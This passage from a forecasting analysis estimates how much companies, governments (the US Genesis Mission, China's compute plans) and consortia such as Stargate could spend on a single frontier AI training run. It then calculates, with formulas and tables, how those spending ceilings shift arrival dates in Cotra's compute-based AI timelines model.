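In the United States, calls for a national project date back to at least November 2024, when a congressional commission on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI its top recommendation. The largest public effort since then is the Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy, which aims to speed up scientific research with AI. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it. Congress has not yet settled the mission's 2027 funding. Both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, but a Senate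 draft would allow about $468 million for work on the mission.

Even if the agencies spent the whole $5 billion on computation in one year, the spending would be 0.015% of GDP, one twenty-sixth of Apollo's peak share. The Senate's $468 million is less than Amazon invests in a day. These figures exclude computation that defence and intelligence agencies buy outside the programme, but those purchases would have to be very large to change the comparison.

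Companies are voluntarily supplying the government with computation, a very small form of pooling. In October 2026, NVIDIA, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others offered the Genesis Mission AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). By late November the total was $2.5 billion, half as much as the agencies had committed.

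China's plans are much larger. Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reported in June that government agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years. State telecom companies such as China Mobile would operate most of them. The plan would average 400 billion yuan ($59 billion) a year, or about 0.3% of China's GDP of roughly 140 trillion yuan, which is not far below the peak-year share of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. But the plan was still at an early stage, and it would pay for many data centres with many uses.

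In September the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a broader plan. The Hangzhou government's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026) puts the plan's cumulative total at 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion). That total also covers mobile networks and other communications, so the plan's target for AI computing is more informative. The target is to increase it from 2,185 to 9,800 exaFLOPS, where one exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second.

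### What changes if China is the funder

In China, it is harder to tell whether a state or a company is paying. In February 2026, the head of the agency that supervises China's central state-owned companies told those companies to become key providers of AI computing (China Daily, 2026). A data centre that China Mobile builds under such instructions is both an investment by a company with its own revenue and part of a government plan. Adding the plan's spending to company investment could therefore count some money twice.

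State direction may matter more in China because private investment is smaller. Moody's expects the leading Chinese technology companies to invest about $140 billion in 2026, less than a fifth of the US total. An extra $59 billion a year would raise that by about 40%. *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026), a commentary in Caixin Global, argues that China has to mobilise state funds and bank credit because its stock market does not supply capital as freely as the American one. It accepts that some of the money would be wasted, but considers this better than falling behind.

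One percent of China's GDP is about $206 billion, compared with $330 billion for the United States, so the size of its economy makes only a moderate difference to the ceiling. The choice of chips makes a larger difference. The Standard (2026) reports that the data-centre plan would require at least 80% domestic technology, and that under earlier guidance, data centres with any state funding were to use only Chinese AI chips. Accepting state money in China can therefore reduce the FLOP that each dollar buys.

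Epoch AI estimates that, at likely prices, NVIDIA's B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit computation per dollar as the Ascend 950DT from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. The two chips offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters more than computation for some work. NVIDIA's advantage is probably larger in practice because Huawei's software is less mature.

Supply is an even tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, less than 4% of NVIDIA's output. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which moves data in and out of the processor fast enough to keep it busy. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of NVIDIA's until 2028.

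The cost of a site in Inner Mongolia gives a rough idea of how much money could be spent on this supply. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's capital cost at $6.4 billion for the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, or about $79,000 per H100 equivalent. At that price, data centres for Huawei's entire 2026 output would cost about $70 billion. The draft plan's $59 billion a year would cover most of that. A budget of 1% of China's GDP would be about three times the $70 billion, and most of the excess would raise prices or be saved for future chips.

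Permission to import chips could therefore help China more than a larger budget. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million of NVIDIA's H200 chips to China in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so these chips would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's output for the year.

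China could also pool the compute it already has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that the country has access to about an eighth of the world's total of 20 million H100 equivalents, or about 2.5 million. On Berg and Ho's assumptions, the combined compute could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about 34 times the compute used to train Grok 4. The true figure would be lower, since many of the chips are old, some are abroad and the rest are scattered across the country.

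China's national computing network partly pools the country's chips. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, the current five-year plan continues work on a system that sends jobs to underused data centres. This gets more useful work out of the chips, but a training run needs thousands of them to exchange data constantly, which is much harder between distant sites than within one.

OODA Loop's *China targets fourfold boost in AI computing capacity by 2030* reports that the ministry's plan also includes clusters of 100,000 AI chips at a single location. Such a cluster of Ascend 950DT chips could do about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, somewhat less than Grok 4 used in 2025. Huawei plans chips with four times the performance by the end of 2028, which would raise that to about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

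Even the 2030 target would leave China with less hardware than the United States has now. If the ministry is counting 16-bit operations, 9,800 exaFLOPS equals about 10 million H100s, less than half of what NVIDIA is producing in 2026. A forecaster modeling a Chinese state project should therefore estimate K first. Until domestic chip production grows several times over or imports resume on a large scale, raising the spending ceiling from 0.4% to 1% of GDP would barely change the arrival date.

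## The ceiling if a consortium pays

A consortium is a group of funders that pay for one project together. Its effect on the spending ceiling depends on who joins:

- Several companies can add their budgets together.
- A state that joins with companies adds public money to hardware the companies have already bought.
- Several states can pay from a larger combined GDP.

In each case the members also have to agree on who pays, who decides and where the hardware goes. Those negotiations can cost more than the smaller members contribute.

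### When a consortium can outspend its largest member

A consortium's ceiling on yearly spending is

d × (B₁ × c₁ + B₂ × c₂ + …)

where B is a member's base and c is the share of it that the member will commit. The base is GDP for a state, and for a company it is the money the company can raise in a year. The coordination discount, d, measures what is left after the members' difficulties in working together. If d is 0.8, the consortium achieves only as much as a single funder would with 80% of the money.

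If the largest member would commit the same amount on its own, the consortium has a higher ceiling only when d is greater than that member's share of the total. Four equal members could waste almost three-quarters of their money and still have a higher ceiling than one of them would alone, but a large member with a few small partners could waste only a little.

| Consortium | Combined commitment per year | Largest member alone | Break-even d | Ceiling if d is 0.5 |
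|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four large companies | $825 billion | $330 billion | 0.40 | $413 billion |
| US government and the six largest US cloud and AI companies | $1,049 billion | $264 billion | 0.25 | $525 billion |
| United States and allies, all at 0.4% of GDP | $284 billion | $132 billion | 0.46 | $142 billion |
| United States at 0.4% of GDP, allies at 0.1% | $170 billion | $132 billion | 0.78 | $85 billion |

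The first row starts from the central case for a single company, in which about half of a $330 billion budget comes from outside investors. Four companies would approach many of the same investors, so the row adds up the companies' own cash but counts the outside capital only once. The allies are the EU, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, with a combined GDP of roughly $38 trillion. Including them slightly more than doubles the GDP base, but it raises the ceiling only a little if they commit a much smaller share of GDP than the United States does.

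In the last row, the consortium can spend less than the United States alone. A forecaster would normally use the US figure, because willingness to spend is the most that *any* funder would pay, and the United States could still fund a project alone. The consortium's lower figure would apply only if the members had agreed to give up their separate projects.

There is little evidence on the size of d. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) cites an experiment in which a small language model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the researchers split the work between separate locations. That would mean a d of 0.43 to 0.59 for a consortium whose members kept their hardware at home. However, the model had only 1.3 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for a frontier run. A consortium could also avoid this loss by building everything at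 one site. The 0.5 in the table is therefore an illustration rather than an estimate.

Free-riding lowers c, not d. A country that expects access to the finished model anyway has a reason to contribute less. A consortium that spends a year negotiating may still reach the same ceiling, but it starts the ramp a year later.

Cotra says she would lower the percentage if the base were the world economy, which fits this formula. A ceiling of 1% of gross world product would be about $1.2 trillion. Poor coordination alone would have to waste nearly three-quarters of that to bring it down to the national ceiling of $330 billion, and a d of 0.5 would still leave $600 billion. Cotra has a good reason to choose a lower percentage, but a world ceiling as low as the national one probably also requires most countries to commit less than the United States would. International science projects do have small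 budgets. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, costs its member states less than 0.01% of their combined GDP a year.

A consortium could also raise the amount that it is rational for companies to spend, which depends mostly on how long their lead over rivals lasts. Rivals that join no longer shorten that lead. But this works only if the close competitors join, including the developers of the best downloadable models. If they stayed outside, the members might have little reason to spend, even with plenty of money.

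### An allied public-private partnership

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a partnership between the US government, allied democracies and leading AI and chip companies. He compares it to the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which developed the F-35 aircraft. The United States led the programme, Lockheed Martin was the main contractor, and the allies' financial contributions affected how much technology they received and how early they got access. He finds CERN a weaker comparison because its research has no significant military use and it can therefore include adversaries.

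The partnership would develop in five phases:

1. The members agree on a pilot project, commit capital and order the next generation of AI chips in advance, since other buyers will already have ordered the current one.
2. They build a cluster, train a frontier model on it and give the participating countries access.
3. If the pilot succeeds, they buy the following generation of chips and train a larger model. They face a new decision of this kind every one to two years.
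4. Chipmakers sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to the partnership for a time. Private and national projects join it or work with smaller models.
5. The partnership becomes a place for monitoring and arms-control agreements with adversaries such as China, which remain outside it.

In the third phase, spending would rise in steps instead of continuously. This should make members more willing to join, because nobody has to promise hundreds of billions of dollars at the start, but several governments and companies would have to approve every increase. The fourth phase matters most for the ceiling because it would bring in the companies' hardware and remove the rivals who could otherwise outspend a badly run consortium.

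Belfield estimates the cost of successive generations of models, in 2023 dollars. The GPT names stand for generations of frontier models in general, and the rows from GPT-5 onwards are projections he made in 2024.

| Generation | Year | Size of the run (FLOP) | Cost of the run | Cost of the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | $10,000–100,000 | $100,000–1 million |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | $1–10 million | $10–100 million |
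| GPT-4 | 2022 | 2 × 10²⁵ | $10–100 million | $100 million–1 billion |
| GPT-5 | 2025? | 10²⁶–10²⁷ | $100 million–1 billion | $1–10 billion |
| GPT-6 | 2028? | 10²⁷–10²⁸ | $1–10 billion | $10–100 billion |
| GPT-7 | 2030? | 2 × 10²⁹ | $10–100 billion | $100 billion–1 trillion |
| GPT-8 | After 2030 | 9 × 10²⁹ | $100 billion–1 trillion | Over $1 trillion |

The dollar figures have held up well so far. The hardware for GPT-6 Astra probably cost $8 billion to $11 billion and the run $400 million to $1.6 billion. Those costs put the model on the border between the GPT-5 and GPT-6 rows, and its year, 2026, falls between the dates projected for those rows. The FLOP figures are less consistent. From GPT-7 to GPT-8, the cost rises tenfold but the size of the run rises only 4.5-fold, even though chips should be getting cheaper.

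On these estimates, a consortium becomes necessary later than it seemed to in 2024. Belfield thought the largest companies might be able to pay for a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars, but only by "betting the company". Amazon now invests $220 billion in a single year. The central ceilings for a single run, $50 billion for one company and $53 billion for a state without pooling, both fall within the GPT-7 row, and only the GPT-8 generation is clearly beyond them.

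Belfield also ranks private, national and allied projects on seven properties. The allied project ranks first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding an arms race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse, and a national project ranks first for security. Private projects rank first for feasibility because several already exist, and the allied project ranks last. These rankings are his judgments, offered as a contribution to a debate. They don't cover budget size, so a forecaster could accept all of them and still expect the allied project to have the highest ceiling. Its low feasibility is a reason to give that ceiling less weight.

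He treats cost-sharing as a separate advantage. Governments would probably borrow the money, and lenders might accept lower interest if several countries each made a moderate bet instead of one country making an enormous one. Companies already expect to profit from frontier AI, so a government would prefer to include their investment rather than replace it. Nationalising the companies could cost trillions of dollars at market prices.

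Keeping d high conflicts somewhat with keeping c high. Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions, with allies consulted and free to leave, and he favours a site in the United States. One decision-maker and one site should reduce waste. But allied parliaments would be paying for hardware they did not control in another country, so they might offer little.

The allies' most valuable contribution may be access to chips rather than money. The Dutch company ASML and firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan control essential steps in making AI chips. By helping the project get more chips, their governments could raise its supply limit, K, as well as its budget. These firms already supply American buyers, so much of the benefit would be priority over other customers. Total chip production would rise only after new factories open.

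Belfield mentions reports from 2024 that the European Commission was considering spending €100 billion on CERN-inspired AI research over five to seven years. That would be €14 billion to €20 billion a year, or roughly 0.1% of the EU's GDP, which is the basis for the allies' share in the last row of the first table. On the assumptions used above for a US state project, the EU could pay for a three-month run costing €3 billion to €4 billion, a few times as much as Astra. Such a budget could start a serious European project but would add only modestly to an American one.

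### What became of Stargate's $500 billion

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* described Stargate in January 2025 as a new company that intended to invest $500 billion in US data centres for OpenAI over four years, beginning with $100 billion "immediately". The consortium's first equity funders were OpenAI, the Japanese investment company SoftBank, the cloud provider Oracle and MGX, which Sherwood News describes as a state-owned fund of the United Arab Emirates. SoftBank was responsible for the finances. The US government announced the project but did not pay for it. The pledge averaged $125 billion a year, or 0.38% of 2026 US GDP, almost the same share as the Manhattan Project or Apollo in its peak year.

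The partners had far less than the pledged $500 billion in hand. According to Introl, a data-centre services company, SoftBank and OpenAI each contributed $19 billion for a 40% stake, and Oracle and MGX contributed $7 billion each. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since $19 billion is 37% of the $52 billion total, but equity appears to have covered about a tenth of the pledge. The blogger thezvi pointed out at the time, in *Stargate AI-1*, that "intends to invest" is a weak promise. Haddon, in *Can Stargate actually spend $500 billion in 4 years?*, found that after six months the consortium had spent only a fraction of its initial pledge.

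More than a year after the announcement, the joint company had no staff and was not developing any data centres, according to an account from The Information relayed in The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. The partners had disagreed about their responsibilities and how to organise the venture. In April 2026, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers* reported the Financial Times's finding that OpenAI had in practice given up on the joint venture. OpenAI now called Stargate an "umbrella for our compute strategy".

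Agreements between two parties replaced the consortium. Oracle and OpenAI agreed on 4.5 gigawatts of capacity and split the risk of delays and cost overruns. SoftBank's energy subsidiary would build and own a site in Milam County, Texas, while OpenAI controlled the design and signed a long lease. These agreements worked better than the joint company had. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that by April it had secured more than 10 gigawatts, a target it had set for 2029. Most of that capacity was only under contract. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven US sites that month, with over 9 gigawatts planned and only 0.6 gigawatts running, all of it in Abilene, Texas.

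The agreements also gave OpenAI access to money it could not raise alone. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had tried to build its own data centres, but lenders would not back such large projects from a company with heavy losses. Oracle could borrow for the projects. *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that in November 2026, after selling $20 billion of debt and shares, Oracle announced that it had all the funding it needed for the contract. A partner with good credit can therefore raise the ceiling by more than its own cash, as Broadcom did for Anthropic.

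There appears to be no published total for the partners' spending by late 2026, but the hardware allows a rough estimate. The Abilene campus, planned for 1.2 gigawatts, was nearly complete in November. At $30 billion to $38 billion per gigawatt, it cost about $36 billion to $46 billion. Oracle was also building at other sites, and it spent $55.7 billion on data centres for all its customers in its 2026 fiscal year (Stan, 2026, *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more*). A total of $50 billion to $100 billion for Stargate therefore seems plausible. If the partners had spent the pledge at an even rate, they would have spent about $230 billion by then.

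The shortfall does not directly measure d. Most of the sites are due to be completed in 2028, so spending would have started slowly even if the partners had agreed on everything. The original pledge may also have been inflated. Still, a forecaster who entered $125 billion a year into a model in January 2025 would have overstated spending in the first two years by a factor of two to five.

### Counting the same dollar twice

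Stargate's members had already planned some of its spending. S&P Global (2025) noted that the first $100 billion reportedly included projects under way before the announcement, such as Abilene, where construction began in the second quarter of 2024. Even less of the money may have been additional for the industry as a whole. Microsoft took on a 900-megawatt site next to Abilene when OpenAI decided against expanding there, and took over the lease for a Norwegian site that OpenAI had planned to use. This suggests that someone would have paid for at least part of the capacity without Stargate, although Oracle's borrowing was probably new.

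Members' budgets also overlap in a second way, because members pay each other. Fortune (2026) reported that SoftBank told reporters in August 2026 it had invested another $20 billion in OpenAI. Suppose OpenAI spent all of it on computing from Oracle, and Oracle used the payments to buy chips. SoftBank's investments, OpenAI's compute spending and Oracle's capital expenditure would each include the same $20 billion, so adding the three budgets would count $60 billion of spending when the consortium had bought only $20 billion of hardware.

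Adding headline totals together can also count the same data centres twice. By September 2025, Stargate's planned sites represented more than $400 billion of investment over three years, according to Fortune (2025). *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (Scott, 2026) reports that Oracle's contract with OpenAI is worth $300 billion over five years. Oracle will own the hardware at five of the seven sites, so the two sums largely cover the same data centres, once as construction costs and once as payments for using them.

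Money from suppliers needs similar care. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) reports that NVIDIA will support a new OpenAI campus in Ohio with as much as $105 billion. If the campus buys NVIDIA's chips, much of any cash NVIDIA provides will come back to it as revenue. A guarantee would require NVIDIA to pay only if OpenAI cannot.

To avoid these errors, a forecaster should count only money that enters the consortium from outside, such as customer payments, taxes, sales of new shares and bank loans, and leave out payments between members. To estimate how much the consortium adds, the forecaster should also subtract what the members would have spent on the same project anyway.

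### A range for one run

Stargate's largest training run so far, OpenAI's Astra, cost about $1 billion, or 0.2% of the $500 billion pledged. Oracle states that the run took place at Abilene. Three months of computation using all 9 gigawatts would cost $19 billion to $30 billion. But the sites are spread over five states, and a slowdown like the one in the small experiment would reduce the value of that computation to between $8 billion and $17 billion. Even a completed Stargate would therefore support a smaller run than the central ceiling of $50 billion for one company.

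An allied partnership could have a much higher ceiling if it included the largest companies' hardware. The cases below use the same assumptions as for a state, with a three-month run on all the hardware.

| Case | Members' commitments | Yearly total | d | Ceiling for one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | United States 0.4% of GDP, allies 0.1%, no companies | $170 billion | 0.5 | 0.05% of US GDP ($17 billion) |
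| Central | The same, plus the six largest US companies | $955 billion | 0.5 | 0.29% ($96 billion) |
| High | United States and allies 0.8% each, plus the six companies | $1,353 billion | 0.8 | 0.66% ($216 billion) |

Companies provide more than four-fifths of the money in the central case, so their participation matters far more than the allies'. The high case nearly equals the 0.64% for a US project that pools the companies' hardware without allies, because a d of 0.8 cancels nearly all of the allies' $304 billion. In the low case, the United States could pay for a $26 billion run alone, and a forecaster should use that figure unless the government has given up its own project.

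## How a change of ceiling moves the arrival date

The ceilings on spending for a single training run range from 0.03% to 0.9% of US GDP across a company, a state and a consortium, while Cotra's is 1%. With Cotra's 2020 inputs, raising the ceiling from 0.03% to 0.9% brings the arrival date forward by about five years if the training requirement is high, and by two years or less if it is low. The dates below are calculated from those inputs and do not appear in Cotra's report.

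### The delay formula

Raising the ceiling has no effect until spending reaches the old ceiling. Once spending is at its ceiling, affordable effective compute grows each year by p + a + y orders of magnitude, where p is growth in price-performance, a is algorithmic progress and y is GDP growth.

Suppose two funders have different ceilings but use the same chips and algorithms. On a logarithmic graph their lines rise in parallel, separated by the logarithm of the ratio between the ceilings. The funder with the lower ceiling reaches the requirement later, by the time it takes to climb that distance:

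delay in years = log₁₀(higher ceiling ÷ lower ceiling) ÷ (p + a + y)

The 2020 defaults give these growth rates:

| Input | Default | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | Price halves every 2.5 years | 0.120 |
| Algorithmic progress | Requirement halves every 2 years | 0.151 |
| GDP | Grows 3% a year | 0.013 |
| Total | | 0.284 |

A ceiling ten times lower therefore costs 1 ÷ 0.284, or about 3.5 years, and a ceiling half as high costs about 13 months.

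The formula applies in full only if both ceilings bind before the requirement becomes affordable. A more general rule covers every case: the arrival date is the later of the date on which the ramp alone would be enough and the date on which the ceiling alone would be enough. For a requirement of R FLOP with 2025 algorithms and a ceiling of c percent of GDP, these dates are

ramp date = 2025 + (log₁₀ R − 26.60) ÷ 0.421

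ceiling date = 2025 + (log₁₀ R − 28.98 − log₁₀ c) ÷ 0.284

The 26.60 is the logarithm of the FLOP that $1 billion buys in 2025, and the 28.98 is the logarithm of the FLOP that 1% of a $24 trillion GDP buys that year. The ramp has a higher growth rate than the ceiling because ramp spending doubles every two years, while the ceiling grows 3% a year. For a requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP and a 1% ceiling, the ramp date is 2042.6 and the ceiling date is 2042.7, so the arrival date is the later of the two, 2042.7.

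Both equations use the default of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025, about a tenth of what Cotra expected in 2022. Grok 4's actual figure is about 1.3 × 10¹⁸, roughly midway between the two on a logarithmic scale. Starting from Grok 4's figure would make the dates 1.8 years earlier where the ceiling determines them and 1.2 years earlier where the ramp does. It would not change the delay between two ceilings that both bind.

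### Dates for each funder

The next table gives the arrival date for three training requirements, all with 2025 algorithms. These requirements are within a factor of two of Cotra's central estimates for the short-, medium- and long-horizon anchors, after five years of algorithmic progress at the default rate. The decimals show small differences and do not imply that anyone could forecast so precisely.

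| Ceiling for one run | Ramp reaches the ceiling | 10³¹ FLOP | 10³⁴ FLOP | 10³⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of GDP | 2035.0 | 2035.6 | 2046.2 | 2053.3 |
| 0.4% | 2039.4 | 2035.4 | 2044.1 | 2051.1 |
| 0.8% | 2041.6 | 2035.4 | 2043.0 | 2050.1 |
| 1% | 2042.3 | 2035.4 | 2042.7 | 2049.7 |
| 2% | 2044.5 | 2035.4 | 2042.6 | 2048.7 |

At 10³¹ FLOP, only the lowest ceiling has any effect, delaying arrival by ten weeks. At 10³⁶ FLOP, every ceiling binds, so each change moves the arrival date by exactly the amount the formula predicts. In the middle column, lowering the ceiling from 1% to 0.1% delays arrival by the full 3.5 years, but raising it from 1% to 2% brings arrival forward by only about seven weeks, because the ramp then becomes the limit.

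The 0.4% and 0.8% rows match the peak yearly budgets of the historical precedents, only part of which would go to a single run. The ceilings estimated for a single run give these dates:

| Funder and case | Ceiling for one run | 10³¹ FLOP | 10³⁴ FLOP | 10³⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, low | 0.03% of GDP | 2037.5 | 2048.0 | 2055.1 |
| Company, central | 0.15% | 2035.4 | 2045.6 | 2052.6 |
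| Company, high | 0.9% | 2035.4 | 2042.8 | 2049.9 |
| State, low | 0.08% | 2036.0 | 2046.5 | 2053.6 |
| State, central | 0.16% | 2035.4 | 2045.5 | 2052.5 |
| State, high | 0.64% | 2035.4 | 2043.4 | 2050.4 |
| Consortium, low | 0.05% | 2036.7 | 2047.3 | 2054.3 |
| Consortium, central | 0.29% | 2035.4 | 2044.6 | 2051.6 |
| Consortium, high | 0.66% | 2035.4 | 2043.3 | 2050.4 |

The three central cases give arrival dates within a year of one another, while the low and high cases for a company are more than five years apart at the two higher compute requirements. Uncertainty about how much a company would spend therefore affects the arrival date more than the choice between a company, a state and a consortium. Replacing Cotra's 1% ceiling with the central company ceiling delays arrival by 2.9 years at 10³⁴ FLOP.

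That delay assumes a company's ceiling stays at 0.15% of GDP until the 2040s. Only the ceiling in the year of arrival affects the date, so if a company's ceiling rose to 0.9% by the late 2030s, arrival would come in 2042.8, almost as early as with Cotra's funder. A forecaster who expects AI revenue to keep growing much faster than the economy has little reason to add the full 2.9 years.

The effect on Cotra's whole forecast depends on how much of its probability falls where the ceiling limits spending. Lowering the ceiling from 1% to 0.15% delays arrival by 2.7 to 2.9 years at the central estimates for the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors, which have a combined weight of 60% in Epoch AI's summary. The delay is about one year for the genome anchor and zero for the short-horizon and lifetime anchors. Each anchor covers a wide range, but the company ceiling would probably delay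 the median by two to three years.

The ramp determines where the ceiling starts to matter. With the default ramp, a 1% ceiling matters only for requirements above 7.7 × 10³³ FLOP, and a 0.15% ceiling only above 2.3 × 10³¹. An older Epoch AI projection was that the cost of the largest run would pass $233 billion in 2040, with a 90% confidence interval of 2033 to 2062. The 1% ceiling would start to matter at 2 × 10³¹ FLOP if spending reached it in 2033, and at about 3 × 10³⁹ if spending reached it in 2062.

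### A state that skips the ramp

The table compares two hypothetical funders with the same spending ceiling of 0.8% of GDP. One is a state that jumps to the ceiling in 2027 and stays there, and the other approaches it along Cotra's ramp.

| Requirement with 2025 algorithms | Gradual ramp | Jump in 2027 | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 2033.1 | 2028.9 | 4.1 |
| 10³¹ | 2035.4 | 2032.5 | 3.0 |
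| 10³² | 2037.8 | 2036.0 | 1.8 |
| 10³³ | 2040.2 | 2039.5 | 0.7 |
| 10³⁴ | 2043.0 | 2043.0 | 0 |

The gain peaks at just under five years for a requirement of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which the state could afford as soon as its spending jumped. Above 3.9 × 10³³ FLOP the gain is zero, because the gradual funder has reached the same ceiling by the time either funder can afford the run.

Other changes to the ramp also matter most when the compute requirement is low. Starting the ramp at Grok 4's cost of about $400 million, instead of $1 billion, delays arrival by 11 months at 10³¹ FLOP and by 10 months at 10³⁴, but not at all at 10³⁶. The central company ceiling matters more when the requirement is high. It delays arrival by 2.9 years at both 10³⁴ and 10³⁶ FLOP, but not at all at 10³¹.

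The jump would require a lot of hardware. At the default price, it would pay for a run of 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2027, close to the lower of Berg and Ho's two estimates for a national project at the end of that year. Their project would have spent much less on the run, because they assumed cheaper computation, but it would have used most of the country's AI chips. A jump in 2027 to 0.16% of GDP, the central ceiling for a state that does not pool hardware, would bring a 10³¹ FLOP run forward by six months instead of three years.

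A programme could also end too soon. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra had in mind spending of up to 1% of GDP for up to five years, though her formula has no time limit. A five-year programme that began in January 2027 would stop in January 2032, about six months before the required 10³¹ FLOP run became affordable at 0.8% of GDP. The state would still own the hardware it had bought, which Cotra's model doesn't account for, but a government unsure of the requirement could easily start too early.

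### When chips and algorithms stop improving

The delay formula assumes steady progress in chips and algorithms, but both eventually level off in Cotra's full model. *Transformative AI and Compute* puts the limit on algorithmic progress at one to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor. The spending ceiling matters more as progress levels off, because better chips and algorithms then make up for less of the missing money.

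| What is still improving | Growth in orders of magnitude per year | Cost of a tenfold lower ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, algorithms and GDP | 0.284 | 3.5 years |
| Chips and GDP | 0.133 | 7.5 years |
| GDP only | 0.013 | 78 years |

The last row applies only to very high requirements. At the default rate, price-performance would not reach Cotra's limit of six orders of magnitude until the late 2070s. Algorithmic progress could reach its limit much sooner. If that limit is three orders of magnitude above the 2020 level, progress stops around 2040, before a 10³⁴ FLOP model is affordable. Arrival then moves to 2045.8 with a 1% ceiling and to 2052.0 with the central company ceiling, so the company ceiling delays arrival by 6.2 years instead of 2.9. If algorithmic progress flattened gradually, the delay would fall between these two figures.

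Slower progress in chips has a similar but smaller effect. A reader commenting on *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* pointed out that the amount of computer memory a dollar buys had risen by only about 18% a year since 2010, compared with the 32% that Cotra's halving time implies. The reader added that memory had not been the limiting cost so far. If memory became the limiting cost and price-performance grew at 18%, a tenfold lower ceiling would delay arrival by 4.3 years.

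### Recent rates of progress

Chips and algorithms have improved faster than the 2020 defaults. The 30% yearly fall in prices that Wiblin cites means price-performance grows 1.43-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates yearly growth of 1.49-fold for the chips sold from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.36 to 1.66. Price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. A rate of 1.4 is a cautious choice for the long run, and using 1.49 would shorten the delays below only slightly.

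Algorithmic progress makes a much bigger difference and is harder to measure. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues) used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold from the falling cost of running models, which is related to training efficiency but not the same. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates 3.5-fold from the length of software tasks that AI can complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold from scores on many benchmarks.

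The table converts these estimates into delays, with price-performance growing 1.4-fold a year and GDP 3%.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in the requirement | Cost of a tenfold lower ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 default | 1.4× | 3.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8× (1.5× to 64×) | 1.6 years (3.1 to 0.5) |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 1.6 years |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× (2× to 37×) | 1.4 years (2.2 to 0.6) |
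| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2× to 6× | 2.2 to 1.1 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× (1× to 50×) | 1.1 years (6.3 to 0.5) |

The ranges are very wide, but most of the central estimates are close to threefold, so a tenfold lower ceiling delays arrival by about 1.6 years. At that rate, the central company ceiling delays arrival by at most 1.3 years relative to Cotra's 1% ceiling.

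Faster algorithms can also make the ceiling irrelevant, since they may make the transformative model affordable before spending reaches the ceiling. If algorithms have improved threefold every year since 2020, the medium-horizon anchor's requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP had fallen to about 1.2 × 10³² by 2025. If the largest run starts from Grok 4's cost and price-performance in 2025, and its cost grows 2.4-fold a year, as Cottier and colleagues found for earlier models, the transformative model becomes affordable in 2030.4. Lowering the ceiling from 1% to 0.15% delays that date by about a week. Astral Codex Ten reports that John Crox obtained a similar date, 2030, by putting recent rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model.

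### If algorithms depend on spending

All of these delays assume that algorithms keep improving at the same pace after spending levels off. That may be wrong, because researchers need computation to test new ideas. Whitfill and colleagues use a model in which, after a period of adjustment, the growth of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to the growth of research compute. If research compute also stays in proportion to the largest run, the algorithm term drops out of the formula:

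delay in years = log₁₀(higher ceiling ÷ lower ceiling) ÷ (p + y)

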